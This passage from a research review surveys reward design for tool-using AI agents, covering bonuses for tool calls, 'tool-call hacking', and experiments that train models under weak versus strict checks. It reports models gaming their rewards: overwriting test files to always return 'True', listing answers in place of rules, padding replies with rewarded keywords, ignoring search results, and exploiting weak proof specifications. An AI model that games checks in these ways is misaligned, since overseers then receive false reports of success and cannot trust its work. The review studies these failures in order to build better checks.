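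These attackers were told to cheat, so we can't predict from the percentages how often an agent in training would cheat, as was also true of the audits. Zeng and colleagues leave it to future work to train an agent with the repaired checks.

### What remains expensive or impossible

Most of the effort goes into deciding what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues needed three weeks and 32 experiments to design their judge, which has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. An AI agent given the same design principles reached about 70% of the judge's quality in a twentieth of the time, but missed some of the changes that helped most.

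Developers can reuse some of the work on checks across many tasks. All the KernelBench tasks share the same checking code, so Zhong and colleagues applied repairs made for one task to the others. The final check for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from the first task itself. Task-specific rules are harder to share, because an exemption that is right for one invoice may be wrong for another.

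A check that forbids every change it doesn't list, as condition 5 does, may reject an agent for adding a harmless note to the supplier's record. *Task Success Is Not Enough* automatically allows a few routine bookkeeping writes. For payments, it seems sensible to forbid all unlisted changes and then read some of the rejected rollouts to find missing exemptions.

Sometimes success and failure leave the same final state. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a task to destroy a file by overwriting it several times. Inside the simulated computer, the result looks the same as if the agent had only deleted the file, so no check that runs there can tell the two apart. In another case from the same audit, an agent had to copy a disk image but instead created a second name for the original file. The contents match, but a better check could catch this trick because the file system records that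 both names point to the same data.

A payment made without the required approval is a similar case, but a check can detect it if the company records each approval and its time. If the manager approves only by phone, even a perfect copy of the database won't show whether the payment was approved.

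## Training experiments that reward the tool call itself

Checking the final state takes work for every task, while a program can compare or count tool calls with almost no extra work. Some developers therefore base part of the reward on the calls, rewarding an agent for matching a reference call, making any call, or making only a few. Training with such rewards usually changes how often agents call tools, but its effect on how often they succeed is much smaller and less predictable.

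### Matching calls can improve answers

Qian and colleagues used the ToolRL reward to train four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They report a 17% improvement over the original models and 15% over models fine-tuned on the same 4,000 examples. Both figures are percentage points, averaged over the four models and three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Original models | Fine-tuned | Trained with ToolRL |
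|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 29.1% | 40.8% | 50.4% |
| API-Bank | 46.3% | 47.2% | 63.5% |
| Bamboogle | 44.2% | 38.0% | 57.0% |

BFCL and API-Bank mostly test whether a model picks the right tool and fills in the right arguments, which is close to what the reward measures. Bamboogle is better evidence about outcomes because it scores only the final answers to its 125 questions, each of which requires combining several facts. All four models improved on it when given a web search tool, although the largest gained only three questions. Learning to match calls therefore helped these models find right answers on a kind of task that the training data did not include.

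The results are less informative about long tasks. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, three of the trained models scored below 4%, and the largest model reached 18%.

Training also changed when the models called a tool. Part of BFCL offers only tools that don't fit the request, so the right response is to make no call. On this part, a model with 3 billion parameters improved from 56% to 85%, but the smallest model fell from 82% to 56%. The smallest model scored much lower with other versions of the reward, at 12% when it got credit only for matching all the calls exactly and 16% when format and correctness had equal weight. Its accuracy on one set of ordinary calls stayed between 76% and 79% throughout, so a benchmark containing only tasks that need a tool would not have shown most of the difference.

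Another version added a reward for longer reasoning. The reasoning got longer, but the smallest model's BFCL score dropped from 46.2% to 33.2%. Of the three models that Qian and colleagues tested this way, only one improved, by less than one percentage point.

A higher training reward also did not always mean a better agent. Models first fine-tuned on 400 examples earned more reward during training but did worse on BFCL and API-Bank. On Bamboogle, the largest of these models made 3.7 searches per question and answered 29.6% correctly, compared with 1.6 searches and 72.0% without the fine-tuning.

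### A bonus for calls that had no effect

An agent that operates a computer can often do the same thing either by clicking through menus on the screen or by calling a tool that changes the document directly. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents both options on 309 computer tasks. With tools available, one model's success rate rose by 4.0 percentage points, while that of a similar model that does not write out its reasoning fell by 5.9 points. The model that improved called a tool on only 55 tasks, although 230 had a suitable one.

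The researchers then tried to increase tool use by adding a bonus for tool calls. The agent earned it for a call that ran without error, was not read-only, and had not appeared earlier in the rollout with the same arguments. They chose these conditions to keep the agent from collecting the bonus by repeating calls or making calls that change nothing. The bonus did not depend on whether the task succeeded.

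The researchers first put the bonus inside the ordinary reward, but averaging and normalisation shrank it to about one ten-thousandth, too small to matter. They then added 0.1 directly to the advantage of each step with a qualifying call, which made the bonus larger than the typical effect of the outcome. Before the bonus, a step's advantage is the rollout's normalised reward divided by the number of steps. If a failed rollout has 20 steps and a normalised reward of −1, an ordinary step gets −0.05, but a step with a qualifying call gets −0.05 + 0.1 = +0.05. Training then makes that call more likely even though the attempt failed.

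Within 23 steps of training on 24 tasks, the share of spreadsheet tasks on which the agent used tools rose from 3% to 33%. Random sampling does not fully explain the increase, because the share also rose from 2% to 29% when the model always picked its most likely next token. But accuracy on the 48 held-out tasks did not change, and none of them went from failure to lasting success. Accuracy was also unchanged on the seven held-out spreadsheet tasks that involved tools.

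The reason was that the calls ran but often did nothing useful. Between 98 and 100% executed without error, but none of 23 find-and-replace calls and none of 16 format conversions did what the agent intended. In some cases the search pattern matched nothing in the document, and the server still reported success. Such a call can earn the bonus, which requires only that the call return without an error.

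Fan and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is "a data problem and not a reward-design problem". They point out that having the model imitate its own better rollouts and adding tool documentation to the prompt also increased tool use without changing accuracy. As a next step, they propose fine-tuning on verified correct calls from stronger models.

This explanation of why accuracy didn't improve is convincing, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen a working search pattern that the agent never writes. Zero successes in 23 calls is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12%, though, so more sampling might have turned up a few. Training without the bonus also didn't raise held-out accuracy in any setting the researchers tried, which suggests that the bonus didn't prevent an improvement.

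Reward design still matters for the other result, the tenfold rise in tool use. A bonus that required the document to change would not have rewarded a replacement that matched nothing. Whether the agent gamed the bonus is debatable, since it could earn extra reward for useless calls but did not become worse at its tasks. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so the exact figures could differ in another run.

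### From every rollout to none

A natural repair is to pay the bonus only when the final answer is right. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, tested this with an agent that answers questions about the position and orientation of objects in photographs. Its only tool zooms in on part of the image. At the start, about 20% of its rollouts used the tool. The researchers trained it in five ways:

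| Training | Rollouts using the tool at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the right answer only | about 2% | 59.2% |
| The same, with the tool forbidden | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for using the tool in a correct rollout | 100% | 59.9% |
| No bonus, but encouragement to vary its output | about 3% | 62.9% |
| The same, with the tool forbidden | 0% | 57.8% |

The bonus drove tool use to 100% but raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points over the answer reward alone. On a second benchmark, which tests depth perception, accuracy fell from 77.6% before this training to 74.5% with the bonus, compared with 76.7% after training with the answer reward alone. Midway through training, the agent with the bonus zoomed in about three times as often per question as the one without it, but its views overlapped just as much, and it was mostly looking at the same parts of the image again.

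GRPO's normalisation helps explain why the condition did so little to restrain the bonus. Suppose all four rollouts on a question give the right answer, and two of them zoom in. Without a bonus, the rewards are equal and the question has no effect on the model. With a bonus, however small, the two that zoomed in get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. As the agent gets better at the task, the bonus becomes the only difference in reward within more of its groups.

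The best result came from rewarding the model for less predictable word choices, which keeps its rollouts varied, with no reward for tool use. The agent trained this way had almost stopped zooming in by the end, but the method helped only when the tool was available during training. Kim and colleagues compare the tool to scaffolding, which supports learning early on and can then be removed. The differences between the first three rows of the table are only about a point, so another training run might change their order. However, the order was the same in a smaller experiment with medical images and a different set of tools, where accuracy was 46.3% without a bonus, 47.2% with a tool-use bonus and 48.8% with the reward for less predictable word choices.

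The opposite mistake is to penalize calls too heavily. *S1-VL* (ScienceOne AI, 2026) describes a case with a model that reads scientific images and can write short programs to crop or enlarge them. To discourage needless calls, the developers made a fifth of the reward depend on efficiency. A rollout with no calls or one call got the full efficiency score, and further calls lowered it. Under this reward, the model learned never to call the tool.

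Making no call was also safer under another part of the reward, because it let the agent skip one of two tests. This part measured whether the reasoning supported the answer and, if the agent had cropped the image, whether the crop showed enough to answer the question.

The revised reward gives no efficiency score to a rollout with no calls, and it gives a separate tool bonus to any rollout with at least one. The first call now adds 0.2 to a reward with a maximum of 1, and the model kept using the tool. ScienceOne AI calls the original behaviour reward hacking, and the term fits the efficiency score. The report does not compare the accuracy of models trained with the two rewards, so it is unclear how many correct answers were lost to the behaviour. The agent in the zooming experiment also stopped using its tool, and its accuracy rose as it did.

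The revised reward may also encourage unnecessary calls, since the first call earns the same 0.2 whether or not it helps. The developers write that a wrong answer reduces the whole reward to 0, but their printed formula omits this rule. Under that formula, a wrong answer with one call could earn as much as 0.5.

### Searches that don't affect the answer

Useless calls are harder to detect when the tool is a search engine. A failed payment is missing from the ledger, but a search changes no such record, and an agent can run one, ignore the results and answer from memory. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this "tool-call hacking" in *Proof-of-Use*. They define it as earning high reward through well-formed calls and correct answers while the agent's reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return.

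This is different from a false pass, because the answer can be right. But the developer can no longer be sure that the answer comes from a source, which becomes a serious problem when a user asks about something the model doesn't know or remembers wrongly.

Their main example is DeepResearcher, a search agent trained with rewards for format and correct answers only. The researchers retrained it with a larger set of tools, including web search, a web page reader, and a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things. During training, the agent concentrated its calls on fewer tools. The researchers measured this with entropy, scaled so that 0 means every call goes to one tool and 1 means the calls are spread evenly. By the end, 94.6% of the agent's calls were web searches and 3.2% opened a page.

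Ma and colleagues also tested whether agents respond to what their searches return. They kept the structure of a search response but replaced its text with the word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to the next step. An agent trained with their method wrote that the response contained nothing relevant and that it would try another tool. Ma and colleagues describe this contrast as consistent across many questions, but they show one example and give no rate.

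The altered response is more direct evidence of gaming than the falling diversity. Falling diversity does not prove gaming, because an agent should rely on one tool if that tool answers most of its questions. An agent could also keep its diversity high by taking turns with all its tools and ignoring every result. DeepResearcher was less accurate with the larger set of tools than with the original set on five of seven question datasets. That gives some reason for concern, but it might only mean that the agent never learned to use the new tools.

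A stronger test would alter the search results in many rollouts and measure how often the answer changes. It would need questions that the model can't answer from memory. Otherwise, an unchanged answer could mean that the agent ignored the results, or that it read them and was right to trust its memory over an altered page.

To make agents use what they find, Ma and colleagues give every search result an ID. After each search, the agent must state whether the results helped and, if they did, cite the IDs of the ones it is using. The reward is the average of three parts:

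- **Citations:** A step earns 1 if its citation is well formed, agrees with the agent's verdict and refers to results that exist. Otherwise it earns −1.
- **Sensitivity to the evidence:** In one step of the rollout, a program replaces the cited text with something unrelated. The reward is higher the more this lowers the probability that the model calls the results helpful. If the agent had called them unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage instead, and the reward is higher the more the probability rises.
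- **The answer:** Early in training, this part mostly measures whether the cited evidence supports the answer. As the agent gets more answers right, the weight shifts to correctness.

The first part would be easy to game by itself, because an agent could cite any result that exists. The second part makes this harder but tests the agent's verdict on the evidence, not its answer, so an agent could learn to recognise unrelated text and still answer from memory. The third part relies on language models as judges.

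The resulting agent outscored DeepResearcher with the larger set of tools on all seven question sets, by 4.2 to 10.6 percentage points. Adding a deliberately irrelevant tool also affected it less, lowering its score on a set of biomedical questions from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

Before reinforcement learning, the new agent learned to imitate rollouts written by OpenAI's GPT-5. Imitation alone doesn't explain its results, because after that stage it still scored below DeepResearcher on every collection. In a separate comparison, training became unstable and often collapsed when the researchers removed the reward for answers that the evidence supports. The accuracy results are good, but they don't measure how often the agent's answers depend on its searches, which is the concern in the definition of tool-call hacking.

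### Paying only for useful calls

The invoice task allows a direct comparison of four ways to reward or penalise calls. Suppose the agent can look things up before it pays. A correct payment is worth 1, and each rule adds or subtracts 0.2 for a lookup:

| Rollout | Bonus for any lookup | Bonus only if the payment is right | Penalty for any lookup | Penalty for a needless lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
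| Guesses the account and pays correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opens invoice 308 and pays correctly | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Opens an unrelated file and pays correctly | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Opens an unrelated file and pays a stranger | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Making the bonus depend on the payment removes the reward for a failed rollout, but opening the unrelated file still earns as much as opening the invoice. Opening the invoice earns more over many rollouts only under the last rule. That rule gives no extra credit for opening the invoice, but an agent that opens it will pay correctly more often than one that guesses.

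Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, use a bonus of the second kind to encourage persistence in a search agent, which often has to rephrase a query many times before the search engine finds the right page. Each tool call adds 0.5% to the reward for the answer, up to 15% after 30 calls. They multiply the bonus by the answer reward, so a wrong answer earns nothing however many searches the agent makes. They avoid an unconditional bonus because it could encourage redundant searches or reward hacking.

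Among equally good answers, however, the one with more calls still earns a higher reward, up to the limit of 30 calls. If every rollout in a group is correct, normalisation again makes the number of calls the main difference between them. The trained agent beat its starting model by 2.1 to 8.7 percentage points on three benchmarks. Nong and colleagues also changed how much of its search history the agent keeps, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus.

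If the developer has a reference call, the reward can also set conditions within the call, as the *MATCH* reward does by requiring the right tool name first. Liu, Yin and colleagues tested this condition by changing the reward and keeping the rest of the training the same:

| Reward | API-Bank | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool name required first | 72.2% | 62.9% |
| ToolRL formula | 65.3% | 60.1% |
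| All or nothing | 64.8% | 57.4% |

Some of the conditional reward's advantage depended on selecting training tasks by difficulty. When they trained on all the tasks instead, it beat the ToolRL formula by only about two percentage points on each benchmark. Giving credit for the tool name alone lowered the API-Bank score to 64.2%. Adding credit for the argument names raised it to 69.5%, so partial credit helped as long as it came after the right tool name.

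Since API-Bank and BFCL mostly score the calls, these results show that the condition helps a model make the right call, but not that it helps the model complete more tasks. The reward neither credits nor penalizes extra calls, so an agent that pays the invoice correctly and then pays it again still gets full marks, as it would under the ToolRL formula.

### Needless calls without a bonus

An agent can learn to make needless tool calls even if its reward doesn't depend on tool use. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter, and rewarded only correct answers. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and half were mathematical. In each experiment, they added an irrelevant piece of text to all the factual questions, such as a label that looked like it came from a web index. They then put the same text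 in front of mathematics questions, where a search doesn't help.

The agent searched on 40.1% of school mathematics questions with the web index label and 0.9% of the same questions without it, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. On harder mathematics the difference was 19.9 points. The agent had learned to search when it saw the label, probably because searching had helped on the questions that carried it. A reward based only on the answer does little to correct this habit, because an agent can search, ignore the results and still solve the problem.

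Sometimes the habit did accompany wrong answers. Another of the added texts was an instruction to put the final answer between tags. An agent trained with this instruction on the factual questions solved 81.6% of the school mathematics questions when they included it and 93.4% when they didn't.

The habit appeared only for the tool that the agent had learned to use well. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics hardly changed. When the researchers instead added text associated with programming to the mathematics questions, the agent did not learn to run needless Python code on factual ones. The meaning of the text also mattered, since programming labels on the factual questions increased searching by at most 3.5 points. When the researchers varied how consistently the added text went with factual questions, the habit was clear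 at 80% or more and nearly absent at 70% or less. They trained each version only once, so these thresholds are rough.

Yang and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 for each call that a language model judged unnecessary. This cut needless searches on mathematics questions to between 0 and 0.3%, with or without the added text. Accuracy did not fall, and with the web index label, the agent solved 92.8% of the school mathematics questions, up from 83.0%.

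This penalty avoids the main problem with the one in *S1-VL* because it doesn't apply to calls that the judge considers necessary. But if the judge is too strict, two calls wrongly judged unnecessary would cancel the whole reward for a correct answer, and the agent might then stop making searches it needs. The results for the penalty cover only mathematics questions, so they don't show whether the agent kept searching as often as it needed to on factual ones.

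The judge also reads only the question, the tool's name and the agent's input, not what the call returned or changed. If a user asks an agent to replace a word throughout a document, the judge would probably consider a find-and-replace call necessary, and it couldn't tell if the search pattern matched nothing.

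## Training experiments that compare a weak check with a strict one

The most direct way to test whether an agent will come to rely on a loophole is to train two copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of steps. The only difference is that one copy earns reward from a weak check and the other from a strict one. Researchers then score both copies with the strict check, ideally on tasks that neither has trained on.

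For the invoice agent, the weak check might search the reply for "paid", and the strict one might check the ledger. Suppose that after training, the copy trained with the weak check passes that check on 95% of new invoices but has paid only 50% of them, while the copy trained with the strict check has paid 60%. The weak check overstates the first copy's success by 45 points, but training with it lowered real performance by only 10 points. A study that trains only the first copy can measure the 45-point gap but not the 10-point loss.

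Most of these experiments use programs, arithmetic or logic puzzles, where a strict check takes little effort. GRPO uses only the rewards, so it reinforces a wrong program that passes the check in the same way as a tool-use run that passes without making the required payment. The size of the effect is harder to generalize to tool calls because it depends on how often the untrained agent finds the loophole by chance and how hard the task is to do properly. Both may be different for an agent that makes a long series of calls.

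### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained models on puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

The weak check applies the model's answer to the trains in the puzzle and tests whether the resulting labels are correct. A model can pass it by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule. The strict check renames all the trains and cars, keeps their colours and other properties, and then applies the same answer. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of trains fails because its names no longer match any of them.

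The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps and tracked both scores, each out of 10. In the copy trained with the weak check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the strict score levelled off while the weak score kept climbing, ending about 3.5 points higher. In the copy trained with the strict check, the two scores stayed almost equal. This is good evidence that the weak check caused the listing, although it comes from one run per check. The strict score levelled off but did not collapse, so the main harm was that the model stopped getting better at finding rules.

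Some finished models had learned to disguise the list. OpenAI's GPT-5 once wrote what looked like a rule but named individual cars one after another. A check that only banned lists of labels would have accepted this answer, but renaming exposes both the plain list and the disguised one.

Renaming would also work for some tool-use agents. If an agent writes a short program that opens an invoice and passes its values to `send_payment`, the check can run the program again on a copy of the company's records with different account numbers. The program will then pay the right supplier only if it reads the account number from the invoice instead of having the old one written into it. An agent that makes its calls one at a time would have to attempt the task again, because its original calls contain the old account number.

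### Leaky tests that did little harm

A weak check doesn't always have this effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang ran the training experiment that Rajan had called for in an audit of coding tests. The weak check used ordinary tests that nobody had weakened on purpose, from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. The strict check instead used about 105 extra tests per problem from MBPP+.

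Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 problems for 400 steps, five times with each check. Before the main runs, Zhang published that a difference of 1.5 percentage points on 292 held-out problems would count as harm. Zhang scored both groups of models with the extra tests.

The models trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than those trained with the extra tests, but scored only 0.20 points lower on the held-out problems. The statistical upper limit on this difference in held-out scores was 0.75 points, half the margin for harm. However, training improved the models by only about 2 points, so a drop of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the gain. The result rules out a large drop in this setting, but the leaky tests may still have lowered scores somewhat.

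False passes also didn't become noticeably more common. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang examined all 2,821 of them and found that 47.6% were wrong code. The rest resulted from other faults, such as an extra test that rejected correct code or used an input the problem did not allow. Counting every disagreement between the two sets of tests as a wrong program would have roughly doubled the number of wrong programs.

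Most of the wrong programs repeated mistakes that the model already made before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra ones. This share predicted which problems would produce false passes during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 problems marked as leaky based on this sample, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

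Zhang also examined 11 recurring wrong outputs across three models. For 9 of them, the output appeared at least as often in the untrained models' false passes as in the trained models'. The models also did not converge on a single trick during training. On the problem with the most persistent false passes, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

False passes occurred in similar places in two other small models, and 45% of one model's false passes and 63% of the other's were actually wrong. Zhang then trained both models for 800 steps and again found no growth. The test was sensitive enough to make this result convincing for one model, but for the other it would have missed a rise of about four points more than half the time.

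This fits the growth condition for false passes. A wrong program that passed earned no more reward than a correct one, so training did not correct these mistakes but created little pressure to make them more common.

### Random errors and repeated ones

The leaky tests accept the same wrong program every time. Other experiments add errors at random, so researchers can control exactly how often a check is wrong. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained a model with 8 billion parameters on MBPP and reversed some of the test results. They drew new errors for each attempt at a problem, so the model could not learn which wrong programs would pass.

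In the main experiment, each error reversed every test result for all attempts in a group. With errors in up to 20% of groups, the average score late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the score with correct rewards. With errors in 30% of groups, it was about 2 points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. These averages are uncertain, and at 20% the true effect could range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

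Training still works despite these errors because the average update still points in the right direction. Flipping every reward in a group reverses all its advantages, so if this happens to 20% of groups, the average update is 80% minus 20%, or 60%, of the correct one.

Errors in individual attempts lowered the score more than whole-group errors, because they can rank a failed attempt above a successful one in the same group. Reversing the results of 10% of individual attempts gave a final score of 0.863, compared with 0.884 for correct rewards and 0.883 for whole-group errors at the same rate. A simulated bank that times out at random would produce errors in individual attempts, so even random errors may somewhat reduce a tool-use agent's performance.

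Tolerance of wrong rewards also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's mathematics score only from 75.9% to 72.0%, while a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed. Rad and colleagues report from their coding experiments that random false passes can do more harm than random false rejections, even when the difference between the true-pass and false-pass rates is the same.

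When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a small language model as judge, the score peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. With a larger judge, the final score was 0.869. The small judge's result looks like gaming, but it comes from a single run, and the researchers did not identify a particular trick.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested repeated errors directly. Their models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, added and subtracted long decimal numbers. With a correct check, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 90% over 500 steps. The researchers then trained the models with checks that contained one deliberate flaw each:

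| Flaw in the check | What the model learned | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | Nothing about the errors | Slower rise, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | To use another format | Slower rise, to a similar level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | To give approximate answers | Stopped rising early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | To begin with "Certainly!" and then mostly reason correctly | Stopped rising early |
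| Accepts any answer containing "python" | To write Python-like code and make up its output | Fell almost to zero |

Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies for this study of 85.6% with a correct check, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". The last two checks have the same kind of flaw, but a model can add "Certainly" to an otherwise normal solution, while "python" led the model to answer by writing code, which it had no way to run.

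To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues use two quantities. One is how often the rewarded feature appears before training. The other is what they call its conditional advantage, the average advantage that rollouts with the feature would have under a correct check:

C = sum of correct advantages of rollouts with the feature / number of such rollouts

For example, suppose an agent makes the payment and writes "paid" in two of four invoice rollouts. In the third it writes "paid" without paying, and in the fourth it asks a question. Under a correct check, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The conditional advantage of "paid" is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3, or about +0.33, because the agent had paid in most of the rollouts where it wrote "paid". If it wrote "paid" only when it had skipped the payment, the conditional advantage would be −1.

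The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage made accuracy collapse, while common phrases with a positive one usually made it level off. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear during training, but those with a positive one could still spread because the model learned them along with correct solutions. These results suggest that a reply-text check would at first do limited harm to an agent that usually writes "paid" only after paying. Once every reply contained the word, the check would give the agent no reason to keep improving.

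A stricter check can even give a worse result. When the researchers accepted approximate answers on only one side of the correct value, the check accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the model ended up less accurate. The one-sided error probably trained the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Similarly, an invoice check that tolerates only overpayments might train an agent to overpay, even though it accepts fewer wrong payments than a check that tolerates errors in both directions.

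False rejections were much less harmful, even in an extreme case. With a check that rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy still rose. The Olmo model instead filled its answers with repeated English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

Using a correct check on one training step in every ten prevented most of the loss when accuracy would otherwise have levelled off. With "python", training still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse took a correct check on every second step. In most cases, the model kept using the rewarded feature but learned to combine it with correct work. A developer who can't inspect the ledger after every rollout might therefore still benefit from inspecting it on some training steps.

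### Gaming that began in fine-tuning

In the experiments described so far, either the check already had a loophole or the researchers added one, and the model had to find it during reinforcement learning. Developers often first fine-tune the model on a stronger model's rollouts, which can contain false passes. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after such fine-tuning.

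Their task is a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and can rewrite both. The weak check runs the test file that the model returns. The strict check evaluates the model's expression against the original puzzle, and the researchers used it only to measure cheating.

Of eight models trained with the weak check and no earlier fine-tuning, two learned to cheat. The other six improved at the puzzle, although they could have used the same loophole.

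For the next experiment, the researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and fine-tuned the models on the 15,599 that passed the weak check. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2%, were cheats. The models hardly ever cheated right after fine-tuning. But during reinforcement learning, cheating peaked at 80 to 90% of puzzles in two of the six previously honest models. One of the two cheated on 96% in the final evaluation.

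Fine-tuning also affected how a model cheated. The model that reached 96% replaced the test with code that always returned "True", as its teacher had sometimes done. A smaller model that had learned to cheat without fine-tuning changed the target number to match an expression it could solve.

The models started cheating earlier when more of their fine-tuning examples were cheats. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20% were cheats. The Llama model eventually cheated about 80% of the time whatever the share, but the two Qwen models cheated less when the share was 5%.

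The most useful comparison changes only the check that filters the fine-tuning data. When the researchers used the strict check to remove all the cheats from that data and then ran the same reinforcement learning, which still used the weak check, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of puzzles. This was the best result of any remedy they tried. A developer who can run a strict check only once may therefore benefit most from using it to filter the fine-tuning data.

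Telling the model not to change the tests also reduced cheating, but it hurt performance on the puzzles, and with the stricter of two such instructions the model solved none. Penalizing cheating in the reward worked better and let the model keep improving. This penalty doesn't require a known correct answer to every puzzle, because a program can compare the returned files with the originals. For an invoice agent, the equivalent would be a program that detects changes to records the agent has no reason to edit.

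The cheating carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, the researchers showed the models up to three tests per problem and used another model to find solutions that merely reproduced the expected answers. In two models, the share of these solutions among those that passed the visible tests rose from 3 or 4% to about 40%. The models couldn't change the tests here, so they had learned something broader than how to edit one file. The rates are approximate because a language model identified the cheating, though its judgments agreed reasonably well with people's.

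*Right in the Right Way* (2026) runs reinforcement learning with the strict check as the reward, which Khalifa and colleagues did not do. It uses the same task, with cheats added to 10% of the example solutions. Training with the weak check quickly led to cheating. Adding a second reward for resembling the examples almost closed the performance gap to a model trained with the strict check. That method depends on most of the examples being genuine solutions.

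### Proofs of the wrong statement

A check can test too little even if an agent cannot pass it without meeting every requirement it tests. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Each task includes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. The verifier passes a program only if it can prove that the program meets the specification for every allowed input.

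The model received a reward of 1 for a proved program, 0.1 for one that compiled but could not be proved, and 0 for changing the specification or switching off the proof. Its average reward on new tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 within 430 steps.

Tan then read some of the programs and found that the model often exploited weak specifications. In a task about packing cowbells, the specification required only a non-negative answer, so the model returned 0. In a task about the area of a farm, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. The proofs were valid, but the model had not solved the intended problems, much as an agent can pass some of τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing.

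Tan had a language model rate the specifications, kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks, and trained the model again. Its average reward on new tasks peaked at 0.247 and was 0.097 at the end. The drop from the first run's 0.581 cannot all be attributed to gaming, because the second run also used different tasks, left out trivial ones and required a different output format. Tan inspected only five tasks at each checkpoint in the first run, so the share of reward that came from weak specifications is unknown.

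*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that calls a verifier, reads its error messages and revises its program. It sets the reward so that cheating always earns less than an honest partial proof. A complete proof earns between 2 and 3 points, and an honest partial proof between 0 and 1. A program that passes because the agent changed the specification earns between −1 and 0, and one that assumes what it should prove earns at most −2.

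Training with partial credit raised the largest model's success rate on new programming tasks from 66.1% to 93.5%, while with an all-or-nothing reward it reached only 71.0%. Neither reward gave credit for cheating, so this comparison supports partial credit but doesn't measure how much gaming the protections prevented. The protections also can't help if the original specification requires too little, as in the cowbell task.

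### Why the results differ

The studies mostly disagree about different kinds of false pass:

| Study | What passes wrongly | Does one trick work on many tasks? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | Many different bugs | No | No clear loss |
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | Random failures | No | Small loss at moderate error rates |
| Helff and colleagues | Lists of labels | Yes | Real progress stops |
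| Egashira and colleagues | Answers with a keyword | Yes | Real progress stops or reverses |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Rewritten tests or puzzles | Yes | Some models cheat almost always |
| Tan | Trivial or copied solutions | On some tasks | High reward, unknown loss |

The difference between repeated and random errors explains part of the pattern, since the random errors mostly weakened the training signal. But the leaky MBPP tests also repeat their errors and did little harm.

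The starting frequency of false passes doesn't explain the difference by itself either. False passes made up about 15% of passing programs in Zhang's untrained model and were almost absent in the fine-tuned models that later cheated on most number puzzles. Frequency matters more when a behaviour is very rare, because training may never sample it. Egashira and colleagues sampled 128,000 rollouts per run, so a behaviour that occurs once in a million rollouts would probably not appear.

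A better explanation is that some loopholes are shortcuts that work across many tasks. Replacing a test with "True" works on every number puzzle, so each success makes the same behaviour more likely on all the others. A bug that gets past the tests for one MBPP problem rarely helps with another. The general shortcuts also passed more reliably than honest work, at least on hard tasks, while the MBPP bugs did not. Researchers could test this by repeating Zhang's experiment with one change. For example, on a few of the problems, the check could accept any program that contains a particular comment. If the explanation is right, the comment should spread even if the overall rate of false passes stays the same.

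Model size could also matter, since Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. But small models can be harmed too, as keyword checks harmed the model with 1.7 billion. In the number puzzles, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did not cheat even after fine-tuning on examples of cheating, while a Qwen model with 3 billion learned to cheat without any such examples. No study here varied size while keeping the model family, data and loophole the same.

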